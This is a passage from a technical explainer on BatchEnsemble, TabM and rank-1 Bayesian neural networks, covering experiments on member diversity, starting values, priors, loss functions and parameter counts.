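BatchEnsemble achieved 64% of the deep ensemble's accuracy gain over a single network on CIFAR-10 and 74% on CIFAR-100. Its calibration nearly matched the deep ensemble's on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 it achieved only 16% of the deep ensemble's improvement. The extra training passes may account for part of BatchEnsemble's accuracy gain, but the dropout network also had 375 passes and gained less.

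Four separate 14-layer networks together used about 10% more memory than BatchEnsemble but were less accurate, reaching 95.59% on CIFAR-10 and 79.09% on CIFAR-100. In machine translation, BatchEnsemble slightly lowered the validation loss of a large model but did not improve its BLEU score, the usual measure of translation quality.

To measure diversity, Wen and colleagues used disagreement divided by the error rate, as Fort and colleagues had done. With all of CIFAR-10 for training, BatchEnsemble's members were more diverse than dropout samples and less diverse than separate networks. With half of the training images or fewer, they were about as diverse as separate networks. The accuracies follow the same pattern:

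| Share of CIFAR-10 training images | One network | BatchEnsemble | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95.22% | 95.61% | 96.09% |
| 50% | 92.20% | 92.93% | 93.01% |
| 20% | 82.32% | 86.08% | 86.17% |
| 10% | 69.37% | 76.75% | 76.77% |

Their explanation is that a network trained on little data stays close to its starting weights, so members that start out different remain different. They attribute the gap with the full training set to the limited range of changes that rank-1 factors can make. They also expect larger networks to benefit more, because the same amount of data is smaller relative to the number of weights.

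### Whether BatchEnsemble is a single model

Zamyatin and colleagues argue that BatchEnsemble behaves more like one network than like an ensemble. They begin with a proof about the weights its members can reach.

Suppose A and B are the weight matrices of two BatchEnsemble members in the same layer. Dividing each entry of A by the corresponding entry of B cancels the shared weights and leaves a matrix of rank 1. The members of a deep ensemble have no such restriction. For instance, A could have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) while every entry of B is 1. Dividing A by B then gives A itself, which has rank 2, so no BatchEnsemble can contain this pair.

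The second part of the proof compares dimensions. Four separate 1,000-by-1,000 matrices correspond to a point in a space of 4,000,000 dimensions. A BatchEnsemble has only 1,008,000 numbers to adjust, so the sets of four matrices it can represent form a lower-dimensional surface in that space. Such a surface has measure zero, just as a line has no area in a plane, so four matrices drawn at random from a continuous distribution have zero probability of lying on it.

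This does not prove that the members must be similar. If the members of an ensemble shared a single weight and were free to differ in all the others, their reachable combinations would also have measure zero, yet the ensemble could be almost as diverse as a deep ensemble. Points on a surface of measure zero can also be far apart. For example, reversing the sign of every entry of r turns W_k into −W_k.

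Wen and colleagues also showed that rank-1 factors can change what a network does. They divided the classes of CIFAR-100 into 20 groups and trained the shared weights on the first group only. For each later group, they trained new factors and a new final layer. Accuracy was comparable to that of progressive neural networks, which add new hidden units for every task.

Zamyatin and colleagues accordingly treat the proof as a reason to measure diversity. They trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 for 75 passes over the data, with four members or four dropout samples, and repeated each experiment with five random seeds. The last column gives the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the members' predictions:

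| | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 94.1% | 0.237 | 0.034 | – |
| Dropout | 93.6% | 0.210 | 0.021 | 0.022 |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 0.230 | 0.032 | 0.002 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 0.152 | 0.007 | 0.037 |

BatchEnsemble achieved about 8% of the deep ensemble's improvement in NLL, and its members were much less diverse than the dropout samples. The divergence between its members was 0.008 on the most severely corrupted images, compared with 0.176 for the deep ensemble, and 0.010 on SVHN house numbers, compared with 0.277. BatchEnsemble distinguished SVHN images from CIFAR-10 images about as well as a single network did.

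A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, over an image. BatchEnsemble normally multiplies all the values in an input or output channel by one number, which leaves the pattern within each filter unchanged. Zamyatin and colleagues also tried rank-1 factors for each filter. With these, divergence on CIFAR-10 rose to 0.010, but accuracy fell to 93.1%. This version also loses most of the memory saving. A 3-by-3 filter has 9 weights and each member adds 6 numbers, so four members need 33 numbers, compared with 36 for four separate filters.

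To rule out effects of convolution, they trained a small fully connected network with hidden layers of 64, 32 and 16 units on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. BatchEnsemble's members almost never disagreed on clean digits, corrupted digits or pictures of clothing, and their weights had a cosine similarity close to 1. Separately trained networks disagreed substantially and had much less similar weights.

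Zamyatin and colleagues note that Wen and colleagues used wider and deeper networks and trained them for much longer. They attribute the difference in results largely to scale, and suggest that much of the reported gain came from greater capacity. Capacity can't explain all of it, because Wen and colleagues still found a gain when they compared BatchEnsemble with a single network of the same architecture.

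### Random signs compared with Gaussian starting values

The two groups also used different starting values for r and s. Zamyatin and colleagues drew the entries from a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, which they say follows the original implementation, although Wen and colleagues describe random signs in their paper.

With standard deviation σ, the cosine similarity between two members' starting weights in a large layer is about

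1 / (1 + σ²)²

The initial similarity between members is 0.64 for σ = 0.5 and 0.98 for σ = 0.1, compared with zero for random signs. With σ = 0.5, only about 2% of the factors are negative, so nearly all units start with the same sign in every member. On MNIST, the similarity after training is close to 1, so training brought the members closer together.

*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* attributes the lack of diversity to rank-1 changes that are too small to counter the gradient shared by all members. This explanation is plausible for factors that start near 1, but less so for random signs, which reverse the sign of about half of the weights. Zamyatin and colleagues did not test it directly.

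Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, compared the starting values directly. They trained a 16-layer network with 2.7 million parameters on CIFAR-10, with four members and ten random seeds. They set aside 2% of the training images for validation and stopped training when the ensemble's NLL on these images no longer improved.

| Starting values | Error | NLL | ECE | Divergence |
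|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, σ = 0.1 | 11.0% | 0.440 | 0.058 | 0.007 |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.5 | 10.2% | 0.363 | 0.041 | 0.026 |
| Random signs | 7.9% | 0.258 | 0.020 | 0.106 |
| Deep ensemble | 6.7% | 0.221 | 0.014 | 0.086 |

Random signs made the members more diverse than the separate networks of a deep ensemble, but the deep ensemble still predicted better. The Gaussian and random-sign versions differ in error partly because the Gaussian versions stopped training after 12 to 14 passes through the data, and the random-sign version after about 40.

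A second experiment helps separate the two effects. Each member had its own set of validation images, shared half of that set with each of two other members, and trained on the rest of the images. The Gaussian versions now trained for more than 50 passes and reached errors of 7.8% and 8.2%, against 8.1% for random signs. Their NLL was still much worse, at 0.430 and 0.456 against 0.259. Starting values therefore affected the quality of the probabilities even when accuracy was about the same.

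The second experiment also showed how strongly the Gaussian members influenced one another. They scored about as well on their own validation images as on their training images, and clearly worse on the test set. A member had never trained on its own validation images, but other members had, so information about those images reached it through the shared weights. With random signs, members scored worse on validation images than on training images, as expected for images they had not seen.

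These results weaken the explanation based on scale. Fredsgaard and Schmidt's network had about a quarter as many parameters as Zamyatin and colleagues' network, and the random-sign version trained for fewer passes, yet its members were diverse. The studies also differed in optimiser and weight decay, and Fredsgaard and Schmidt gave each member its own normalisation layers, so starting values may not explain the whole difference. But the evidence that BatchEnsemble acts as a single model comes from networks with Gaussian starting values, and it may not apply to random signs. Fredsgaard and Schmidt leave open whether Gaussian values work better in very large models, where some researchers have used them.

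### TabM, a version for tabular data

*TabM* (Gorishniy, Kotelnikov and Babenko, 2025) adapts BatchEnsemble to tabular data, where each row is an example and each column is a feature. The base network is a multilayer perceptron, a stack of fully connected layers. TabM has 32 members, each with its own output layer. Training minimises the average of the members' individual losses, and the final prediction is the average of their outputs.

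They developed the design in steps and tested each version on 46 datasets with between 1,800 and 723,000 training rows. The table gives the average improvement over a single perceptron, in accuracy or a similar score for classification and in the share of variance explained for regression:

| Version | Improvement |
|---|---|
| 32 perceptrons, tuned and stopped separately | 0.96% |
| 32 perceptrons, tuned and stopped as an ensemble | 1.42% |
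| BatchEnsemble with random signs | 1.86% |
| The same without the first layer's input factors | 1.00% |
| Only the first layer's input factors | 1.96% |
| All factors, with random signs only in the first layer's input factors (TabM) | 2.15% |

The improvements varied widely between datasets, with standard deviations of 1.6 to 2.8 percentage points, so the smaller differences in the table are less certain.

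Gorishniy and colleagues give two reasons for the gain. The first is that the members train together. When networks train separately, each stops when its own validation score is best, but a member that overfits slightly can still improve the average. Networks that train together can stop when the ensemble is at its best. Fredsgaard and Schmidt found the same advantage for deep ensembles, with lower error and NLL when they based stopping on the ensemble's score.

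The other reason is weight sharing, which improved the score from 1.42% to 1.86% even though it greatly reduced the number of parameters. Gorishniy and colleagues interpret it as regularisation, a restriction that limits overfitting. They also found that sharing leaves fewer hidden units unused, since 14% never became active in a version with only the first input factors, compared with 29% in a single perceptron.

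The first layer's input factors matter most because they give each member a different version of the features before the shared weights mix them. In TabM, all the other multiplicative factors start at 1, so they have no effect at first but can change during training. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* found that no reduced version of BatchEnsemble consistently matched the full method, but it tested different reductions. It removed one kind of factor, or the members' separate biases, throughout the network, whereas Gorishniy and colleagues kept only one set of factors, in one layer.

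The individual members of TabM are weak. The best of the 32 scores 0.06% below a single perceptron, while averaging their predictions gives a score 2.15% above it. Gorishniy and colleagues examined training curves on four datasets for the version with only the first input factors. Each member overfitted more than a single perceptron did, but their average had a lower test loss. Averaging identical predictions would change nothing, so the members must differ, unlike those in the experiments of Zamyatin and colleagues. Most members are also dispensable, since a selection procedure that kept about 9 of the 32 on average still improved on the single perceptron by 2.02%.

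Performance declined with too many members, perhaps because one set of weights can support only a limited number of useful ones. Wider and deeper networks could support more. Gorishniy and colleagues report that tuned TabM models had 1.4 million parameters on average, compared with 1.0 million for tuned single perceptrons.

Gorishniy and colleagues also ranked TabM against other methods, counting small differences as ties. Its average rank was 2.8, compared with 5.5 for a single perceptron and 3.2 to 3.4 for three widely used methods based on decision trees. The version with only the first input factors reached 1.7 when they added a learned transformation of each numerical feature. They measured predictive performance and speed, but left uncertainty estimates and the detection of unfamiliar inputs to future work. AutoGluon, a library for automated machine learning, includes TabM and lists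 it among the top performers on the TabArena benchmark.

Separate training still gives a small further gain. The version with transformed features improved on a single perceptron by 2.92%, and averaging five separately trained copies of it raised the improvement to 3.20%.

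## How a rank-1 Bayesian neural network is built

A BatchEnsemble member has one fixed value for each entry of its vectors r and s. Dusenberry and colleagues replace these values with probability distributions, so each member becomes a mixture component with nonzero width. The shared weights remain a point estimate.

### Random factors and fixed weights

As in BatchEnsemble, the weight matrix of a layer is

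W′ = W ∘ (r sᵀ)

The prior on the entries of r and s usually has mean 1, the value that leaves W unchanged. The approximate posterior is a mixture of K components, and in each component every entry of r and s has its own mean and standard deviation.

Suppose that in one component all these means are 1 and all the standard deviations are 0.1. Each draw multiplies the weight in row i and column j by r_i s_j, which has a standard deviation of about 0.14. Two weights in the same row share r_i, and two in the same column share s_j, so in either case their relative changes have a correlation of about 0.5. Weights that share neither a row nor a column vary independently, as all weights do under a factorised Gaussian.

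The spread of a weight is also proportional to its size. In this example, a weight of 2 has a standard deviation of 0.28, a weight of 0.02 has one of 0.0028, and a weight of zero always stays at zero. The method therefore can't express much uncertainty about a small weight, even if the data hardly constrain it. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) accordingly describes rank-1 methods as limited to rescaling an existing matrix. (It writes the multiplier as 1 + r sᵀ, whereas the original is r sᵀ alone.)

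Kingma, Salimans and Welling (2015) had already used random scales on deterministic weights in *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick*. They multiplied all the weights leaving an input unit by one Gaussian variable with mean 1 and fitted the weights by maximum likelihood. This amounts to a rank-1 network with a single component in which only s is random.

*Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) offers some theoretical support for leaving most weights fixed. It proves that several simple architectures with only some random quantities can approximate any distribution of outputs given inputs, if the networks are large enough and continuity conditions hold. This adds little for classifiers, because a network with no randomness can already output any set of class probabilities. The result also covers only what a network can represent, so training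 may still produce the wrong uncertainty about its weights.

### The loss

For a batch of B examples out of N, the loss is

L = −(N/B) Σ_b E_q[log p(y_b | x_b, W, r, s)] + KL(q(r) ‖ p(r)) + KL(q(s) ‖ p(s)) − log p(W)

- The first term is the expected negative log-likelihood, scaled up from the batch by N/B. It averages over draws of r and s, so W has to fit the labels under many different rescalings.
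- The second term penalises the distribution of r for moving away from its prior. For a single Gaussian component, each entry contributes the amount given earlier for a weight in a factorised Gaussian, with μ − 1 in place of μ because the prior has mean 1.
- The third term does the same for s.
- The last term comes from a Gaussian prior on W with mean zero. It is ordinary weight decay.

The two KL terms are much smaller than in a network with a distribution on every weight. Narrowing every distribution to a tenth of its prior's width adds about 66 million nats to the KL divergence in the factorised Gaussian network, but only about 36,000 nats with 20,000 factors. This is less than the log loss of 115,000 nats from guessing uniformly on the CIFAR-10 training labels, so the data can outweigh the prior.

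*Tackling covariate shift with node-based Bayesian neural networks* (Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues, 2022) derives the same loss by using a point mass as the approximate posterior for W. The KL divergence of this point mass from the prior is −log p(W) plus an infinite constant, which can be dropped because it is the same for every value of W. Dusenberry and colleagues call W a maximum likelihood estimate, but weight decay in the loss makes it closer to a posterior peak, which is how Trinh and colleagues describe it.

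### A separate draw for each example

Training estimates the first term of the loss from random draws, which makes the gradient noisy. The simplest approach draws one set of weights for the whole batch. Kingma and colleagues show why this is inefficient. If L_i is the log-likelihood of example i under its draw, the variance of the estimated data term is

N² [Var(L_i)/B + ((B − 1)/B) Cov(L_i, L_j)]

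The variance term shrinks as the batch grows, but the covariance term barely changes because all the examples share the same draw. With a variance of 1, a covariance of 0.1 and a batch of 128, the bracketed sum is 0.107. If each example has its own draw, the covariance is zero and the sum falls to 0.008, about 14 times smaller. The analysis covers the loss estimate, but the gradients showed the same pattern in the experiments.

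Drawing separate weights for each example is impractical when every weight has its own distribution. For a batch of 128 examples, a 1,000-by-1,000 layer would need 128 million random numbers, and each example would need its own matrix multiplication. With rank-1 factors, the layer needs only 128 × 2,000 = 256,000 random numbers. All examples still share the same W, so BatchEnsemble's batched multiplication works unchanged.

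For example, let W have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), let both entries of r be 1, and let two examples have the same input, (5, 1):

- The first example draws s = (1.1, 0.9). Its scaled input is (5.5, 0.9), and W turns this into (7.3, 20.1).
- The second example draws s = (0.8, 1.2). Its scaled input is (4, 1.2), and W turns this into (6.4, 16.8).

Without noise, both outputs would be (7, 19).

Kingma and colleagues gave each example separate noise in another way. When the weights of a fully connected layer have independent Gaussian distributions, its outputs before the activation function are also Gaussian, so their method samples those outputs directly. Rank-1 sampling doesn't need a formula for the outputs' distribution, so it also works exactly for convolutional and recurrent layers and for factors with any distribution.

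Kingma and colleagues also measured gradient variance with one random scale per input unit, in a network with three hidden layers trained on handwritten digits:

| | Top layer, 10 passes | Top layer, 100 passes | Bottom layer, 10 passes | Bottom layer, 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One draw per batch | 310,000 | 20,000 | 5,000 | 1,100 |
| One draw per example | 29,000 | 5,800 | 880 | 530 |
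| No noise | 7,100 | 980 | 430 | 120 |

Separate draws reduced the variance by a factor of 2 to 11.

Dusenberry and colleagues also credit the smaller number of random quantities, tens of thousands instead of millions. Having fewer should help, because when a thousand random numbers affect one output, it is hard to tell how each changed the loss. A single factor changes a whole row or column of weights together, so its effects are less likely to cancel. In Kingma and colleagues' experiments, the top layer's variance after 10 passes was 29,000 with shared scales and 7,800 with independent weight noise, using their best estimator for each. The two networks also differed when the noise was off, so this isn't a clean comparison. Still, the clearest advantage of short vectors is that they make separate draws practical.

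### Multiplicative and additive noise

Rank-1 factors multiply the weights, but one could also add noise to them. For a Gaussian factor r_i = μ_i + σ_i ε, where ε is standard normal noise,

w_ij r_i = w_ij μ_i + w_ij σ_i ε

The result is a rescaled weight plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of |w_ij| σ_i. Multiplicative noise is therefore additive noise with this standard deviation, and the two forms otherwise differ only in their mean. Dusenberry and colleagues argue that this difference is often redundant, because a layer's biases and skip connections (which add its input to its output) can compensate for it. The same reasoning applies to any distribution that can be shifted and stretched, including the Cauchy.

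The equivalence requires the additive noise to scale with each weight. If a row contains weights of 2, 0.02 and 0, and the sampled r_i is 1.1, the weights become 2.2, 0.022 and 0. Adding 0.1 to every weight instead would give 2.1, 0.12 and 0.1, which changes the small weights far more in proportion. Adding a separate rank-1 matrix to W therefore gives a different model.

### Priors on the factors as priors on the weights

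A prior on the factors also implies a prior on the final weights. Nalisnick, Hernández-Lobato and Smyth (2018), in *Dropout as a Structured Shrinkage Prior*, prove this for networks that multiply each hidden unit by a random variable ξ:

1. Draw a weight from a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and multiply it by ξ. For a given ξ, the product is Gaussian with standard deviation |ξ|σ.
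2. Averaging over ξ gives a mixture of Gaussians with different widths, called a Gaussian scale mixture.
3. Multiplying a unit's output by ξ has the same effect as multiplying all its outgoing weights by ξ. These weights therefore share one random width.

The result involves no approximation, because the scale moves from the unit to its weights before the next activation function. Different distributions for ξ produce several well-known priors:

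| Distribution of ξ | Prior on each weight |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 at random, as in dropout | Spike-and-slab: either exactly zero or Gaussian |
| Rayleigh | Laplace |
| Inverse Nakagami | Student-t |
| Half-Cauchy | Horseshoe: a sharp peak at zero with heavy tails |

The shared width lets a network switch off whole units. If ξ is close to zero, so are all the unit's outgoing weights.

In a rank-1 network, the weight in row i and column j has width |r_i s_j| σ, so it shares one scale with its row and another with its column:

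p(W′) = ∬ N(W′ | 0, (r sᵀ σ)²) p(r) p(s) dr ds

This is a hierarchical prior, in which one level of random quantities sets the widths for the next. Writing the weights as a product of W and the factors is called a non-centred form, since W and the factors are independent under the prior. The alternative is to learn the final weights and their widths directly. *Model Selection in Bayesian Neural Networks via Horseshoe Priors* (2017) points out that the weights and widths are then strongly correlated, because a small width requires small weights, and uses the non-centred form to avoid this.

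The non-centred form, which Dusenberry and colleagues write removes correlations from the posterior, removes only those that come from the prior. The data create others. Doubling r_i and halving row i of W gives the same network, so the data only constrain their product. A rank-1 network keeps W fixed, so it doesn't have to represent this correlation.

The hierarchy is also weak at the settings used for the Gaussian networks on CIFAR-10. With r and s both drawn from a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, the final weights have a kurtosis of 3.24. Kurtosis measures how heavy a distribution's tails are, and a Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3, so the implied prior on any single weight is almost Gaussian.

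### Gaussian and Cauchy factors

The Cauchy distribution has a similar peak to the Gaussian but much heavier tails. A Cauchy variable is more than ten times its scale away from the centre about 6% of the time, while the chance of a Gaussian variable being more than ten standard deviations away is less than 1 in 10²². The Cauchy's tails are so heavy that it has no mean or variance.

This changes how strongly the prior keeps the factors near 1. Suppose a factor's posterior is centred at −1 and the prior at 1, both with a spread of 0.1. The KL term is 200 if both are Gaussian and log 101, or about 4.6, if both are Cauchy. A Cauchy prior therefore allows a few factors to move far from 1 or change sign with only a small KL penalty.

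Dusenberry and colleagues expect heavy tails to push the network's activations further apart during training, so that unfamiliar inputs cause less of a mismatch later. Research on ordinary weights also gives some support for heavy-tailed priors. *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (2021) found that trained weights in small fully connected and convolutional networks had heavier tails than a Gaussian. In a deeper network, the lower layers also had heavier tails, but the higher layers were close to Gaussian. *Posterior and variational inference for deep neural networks with heavy-tailed weights* (2024) notes that even with Gaussian weights, activations become more heavy-tailed in deeper layers. Neither finding is about factors that multiply a trained matrix.

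Dusenberry and colleagues found that Cauchy factors did better than Gaussian ones on most CIFAR scores but not on ImageNet, and results on hospital records were mixed. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the prior, because the Cauchy networks also had Cauchy posteriors and, on the image tasks, used four draws per component for prediction, while the Gaussian networks used one.

A Cauchy posterior makes the exact value of the first loss term infinite. In the last layer, a factor multiplies the score for a class, so if a large factor favours the wrong class, the negative log-likelihood grows in proportion to it. The average size of a Cauchy variable is infinite, so the average negative log-likelihood is infinite too. Training uses only a finite number of draws, so the problem usually doesn't show, but an extreme draw can produce a huge gradient. *Model Selection in Bayesian Neural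 Networks via Horseshoe Priors* had already noted that Cauchy posteriors lead to high-variance gradients.

Dusenberry and colleagues suspect that unstable training explains the weaker results in deeper and recurrent networks. They suggest combining heavy-tailed priors with lighter-tailed posteriors. This is possible with a Cauchy prior and a Gaussian posterior because the KL divergence of the posterior from the prior is finite. It would be infinite if the two distributions were swapped.

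### Testing the choice of factors

Dusenberry and colleagues tested whether both vectors need distributions. On CIFAR-10, they trained versions with a distribution over only r, only s, or both. When only one vector had a distribution, they trained a point estimate for the other. The three versions had similar accuracy on clean test images and differed slightly in NLL and ECE. On corrupted images, the version with both distributions was best on all three measures. They ran each version only three times.

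They suggest that it helps to vary the uncertainty of a layer's inputs and outputs separately. But using two random vectors may help simply because it adds more noise. If both vectors have the same spread, using both instead of one increases the relative standard deviation of a weight from 0.10 to 0.14. The vectors' effects also overlap because, as in BatchEnsemble, a positive output factor and the matching input factor in the next layer act as a single factor on the hidden unit, unless there are biases or skip connections.

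A second experiment compared Gaussian factors, which can be negative, with log-normal factors, which are always positive. On clean images, accuracy was similar and the Gaussian factors had better NLL and ECE. On corrupted images, NLL was about equal and neither version was clearly better overall. These results, again from three runs of each version, give limited support to the claim that real-valued factors typically do better. The Gaussian version also had an extra setting to tune, the mean of its prior.

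The signs of the factors r_i and s_j don't affect the implied prior, because a Gaussian with mean zero is symmetric and its width depends only on the size of r_i s_j. The signs do matter once W has fixed values, as with the random signs in BatchEnsemble. However, a Gaussian prior with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1 gives almost no probability to negative factors.

### What Theorem 1 proves

Rank-1 factors can produce only some of the possible changes to a weight matrix. In their Theorem 1, Dusenberry and colleagues compare them with changes to the full matrix. They take a fully connected network with weights W* at a local minimum of a function f. The weights W vary randomly around W*, and in each layer their covariance has the form

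E[(W − W*)_ij (W − W*)_kl] = W*_ij Σ_jl W*_kl

where Σ is a covariance matrix with one row and one column per input. (The paper prints the index of Σ as jk, but the proof needs jl.) Now let r equal 1 and let s vary around 1 with covariance Σ. The theorem is that, summed over layers and training examples,

E⟨W − W*, ∇²_W f (W − W*)⟩ = E⟨s − 1, ∇²_s f (s − 1)⟩

Here ∇²f is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how f curves. To second order, random changes to the full matrix and random changes to s have the same average effect on f.

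The theorem follows mainly from its assumption about the covariance. When only s is random, each weight changes by W*_ij (s_j − 1), and these changes have the same covariance that the theorem assumes for the full matrix. The average of a quadratic expression depends only on these second moments, so the two sides must be equal.

Dusenberry and colleagues conclude that the factors can encode a wide range of fluctuations, since Σ can be any covariance matrix. But a general covariance matrix for the weights of a 1,000-by-1,000 layer has about 500 billion separate entries, while Σ has only 500,500. In their experiments each factor had its own standard deviation, so s had 1,000 adjustable variances in each component. Even the factorised Gaussian doesn't fit the assumed form, because it makes the weights in a column independent, while the assumed form makes them perfectly correlated, positively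 or negatively.

The theorem also covers only the region around one minimum. It doesn't show that rank-1 factors can reach other modes or that different components will compute different functions.

The proof also has a problem with rectified linear units, which standard residual networks use. Its formula for the Hessian contains the second derivative of the activation function, which is zero for these units except at an input of zero. In the theorem, f is a weighted sum of the last layer's units. With rectified linear units, this sum is piecewise linear in the weights of any one layer, so both sides of the equation are zero.

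An ordinary training loss still has curvature in such a network. Botev, Ritter and Barber (2017), in *Practical Gauss-Newton Optimisation for Deep Learning*, give the full formula for the curvature H_h with respect to a layer's values before activation:

H_h = B_h W_{h+1}ᵀ H_{h+1} W_{h+1} B_h + D_h

B_h contains the first derivatives of the activation function, and D_h contains the terms with its second derivatives. Dusenberry and colleagues keep only the part that corresponds to D_h. For rectified linear units, D_h is zero, but the part they drop propagates the curvature of the loss back from the output.

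Using the full H_h repairs the proof. The change in a layer's values before activation is (W − W*)x in one case and W*((s − 1) ∘ x) in the other. Both changes have the same covariance, so their average effect is equal for any H_h. The theorem then holds for rectified linear units with an ordinary loss, but it still depends on the same restrictive assumption.

### Counting the parameters

A Gaussian component needs a mean and a standard deviation for each entry of r and s. A layer with m outputs and n inputs therefore has mn + 2K(m + n) parameters, not counting biases. For a 1,000-by-1,000 layer:

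| | Parameters | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights only | 1,000,000 | – |
| BatchEnsemble, 4 members | 1,008,000 | 0.8% |
| Rank-1, 1 Gaussian component | 1,004,000 | 0.4% |
| Rank-1, 4 Gaussian components | 1,016,000 | 1.6% |
| Rank-1, 10 Gaussian components | 1,040,000 | 4% |
| Factorised Gaussian on every weight | 2,000,000 | 100% |

A Cauchy component needs the same number, since it has a centre and a scale for each entry.

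In Dusenberry and colleagues' ImageNet results, the rank-1 network with four components has 26.0 million parameters, compared with 25.6 million for the ordinary network and 25.8 million for BatchEnsemble. Four components therefore add about 0.4 million parameters, or 1.6%. These results don't support their claim, repeated in the abstract on Google's research site, that a mixture of ten components increases the parameters of a 50-layer residual network by only 0.4%.

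At that rate, each component adds about 0.4% and ten would add about 4%. Rounding can't explain the gap between 4% and the headline number, because the printed figures imply an increase of at least 3% for ten components. The headline number fits a single Gaussian component. Even 4% is far below the 900% increase needed for ten separate networks.

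## How the mixture posterior is trained

Training a rank-1 network fits one set of shared weights W and K sets of means and standard deviations for the factors, one per mixture component. The components share almost all their parameters, so whether they reach different solutions or the same one depends largely on the loss and the starting values.

### One training step

Suppose the network has four components and a batch contains 128 images. Dusenberry and colleagues train it as follows:

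1. Copy the batch four times, labels included, and assign one copy to each component. This gives 512 rows.
2. For every row and every layer, draw r and s from the distributions of that row's component. Each Gaussian entry is μ + σε, with fresh standard normal noise ε.
3. Run all 512 rows through the network together, with the same batched multiplication as in BatchEnsemble.
4. Compute minus the log of the probability given to the correct label in each row, and average over the rows.
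5. Add the KL term, divided by the number of training images, and the weight decay on W.
6. Compute the gradients and update W, the means and the standard deviations.

The division in step 5 turns the loss for the whole training set into a loss per image. *Bayesian Layers* (2019), which describes part of the Edward2 software library that the rank-1 code uses, also adds up the KL terms of all the layers and divides the sum by the size of the dataset.

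All 512 rows contribute to the gradient of W, but only a component's own 128 rows contribute to the data gradient of its means and standard deviations. Suppose a factor has μ = 1 and σ = 0.1, and the draw is ε = 2, so the sampled value is 1.2. If the derivative of the loss with respect to this value is 0.5, the gradient is 0.5 for μ and 0.5 × 2 = 1 for σ. The update lowers both, because reducing either one lowers the sampled value and therefore the loss.

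Each component trains on every image in the batch, whereas each member in the original BatchEnsemble experiments trained on only a quarter of the images. Copying the batch for each component gives it more data per pass, but the computation per pass grows in proportion to K.

### Starting values and the KL schedule

The standard deviations start near zero, so the first samples are close to the means and early training resembles BatchEnsemble's. This lets the network learn the task before much noise is introduced.

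The KL term penalizes these small initial standard deviations. With a prior standard deviation of 0.1 and an initial one of 0.001, each factor adds about 4.1 nats, or 82,000 for 20,000 factors. That is most of the 115,000 nats of total loss that a network has on the CIFAR-10 training labels when it guesses uniformly. Dusenberry and colleagues therefore multiply the KL term by a weight that rises from near 0 to 1 during training. If the weight rose linearly over 200 passes through the data, the KL term would have a quarter of its full strength after 50 passes. As the weight grows, the KL term pushes the standard deviations up towards the prior's, while the data term pushes them down wherever noise makes the predictions worse.

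Dusenberry and colleagues also tried a larger initial standard deviation of √(p/(1 − p)), where p is a dropout rate. This matches the relative noise that dropout adds to a unit. Rates of 0.1 and 0.3 correspond to standard deviations of 0.33 and 0.65. Higher rates lowered both accuracy and calibration error and left the NLL roughly unchanged. Dusenberry and colleagues recommend the near-zero initial standard deviation because it gives higher accuracy, although calibration is slightly worse.

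The initial means follow BatchEnsemble and are either random signs or draws from a Gaussian centred on 1. Random signs conflict with a Gaussian prior that has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. Each mean of −1 adds 200 nats to the KL term, as worked out earlier, so if half of 20,000 factors start at −1, they add 2 million nats, about 17 times the loss from uniform guessing. The gradual schedule delays the prior's pull toward 1 but doesn't remove it, so some of the initial diversity may disappear as the KL term reaches full strength.

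### Two ways to combine the components' losses

The loss in step 4 averages the components' log-likelihoods. One could instead average their probabilities first and then take the logarithm, which is how the finished network makes and scores its predictions. If component k gives the correct label a probability of p_k, the two quantities to maximise are

A = (1/K) [log p₁ + … + log p_K]

M = log[(p₁ + … + p_K) / K]

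By Jensen's inequality, the average of the log probabilities (A) is never larger than the log of the average probability (M). With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, A = (−0.105 − 2.303)/2 = −1.204, while M = log 0.5 = −0.693.

The gradient of A is simple, because the derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives:

∇A = (1/K) Σ_k ∇log p_k

For M, the chain rule gives Σ_k ∇p_k divided by Σ_j p_j. Since ∇p_k = p_k ∇log p_k, this becomes

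∇M = Σ_k [p_k / Σ_j p_j] ∇log p_k

Both gradients are weighted averages of the components' gradients. A weights every component equally (0.5 and 0.5 in the example), while M weights each one by its share of the total probability (0.9 and 0.1).

These weights are only part of the effect, because ∇log p_k also depends on how wrong the component is. In a classifier that turns scores into probabilities with a softmax, raising the correct class's score increases log p_k at a rate of 1 − p_k. Multiplying this rate by the weight gives the upward push on the score:

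| Probability for the correct label | Weight in A | Push in A | Weight in M | Push in M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

A pushes the weak component nine times as hard as the strong one, while M pushes both equally. The difference between A's and M's push on a component grows as that component gets worse. If the second probability were 0.001 instead of 0.1, the push on that component would be about 0.5 with A and 0.001 with M. Training on M can therefore leave a component wrong on an image as long as another component gets it right.

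Dusenberry and colleagues describe M as the tighter bound on the log marginal likelihood, the logarithm of p(D) in Bayes' theorem. That is correct for one image, but not for a sum over images. Suppose one component gives the correct labels of two images probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9. If the components are equally likely under the prior and the posterior, p(D) is 0.09 and its logarithm is −2.41. Summing A over the two images also gives −2.41, but summing M gives −1.39, which is too high to be a lower bound. The sum of M measures how well the averaged predictions fit each training label, whereas p(D) is high only if a single component explains both images.

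In the paper's experiments, training on A generalised better than training on M. The released code also uses A. It repeats the labels for each component and averages the cross-entropy (here, the negative log-likelihood, or NLL) over all the copies. It is surprising at first that A generalised better, because the test NLL uses the averaged probabilities, so M is closer to the test metric.

### Why training on the combined prediction can fail

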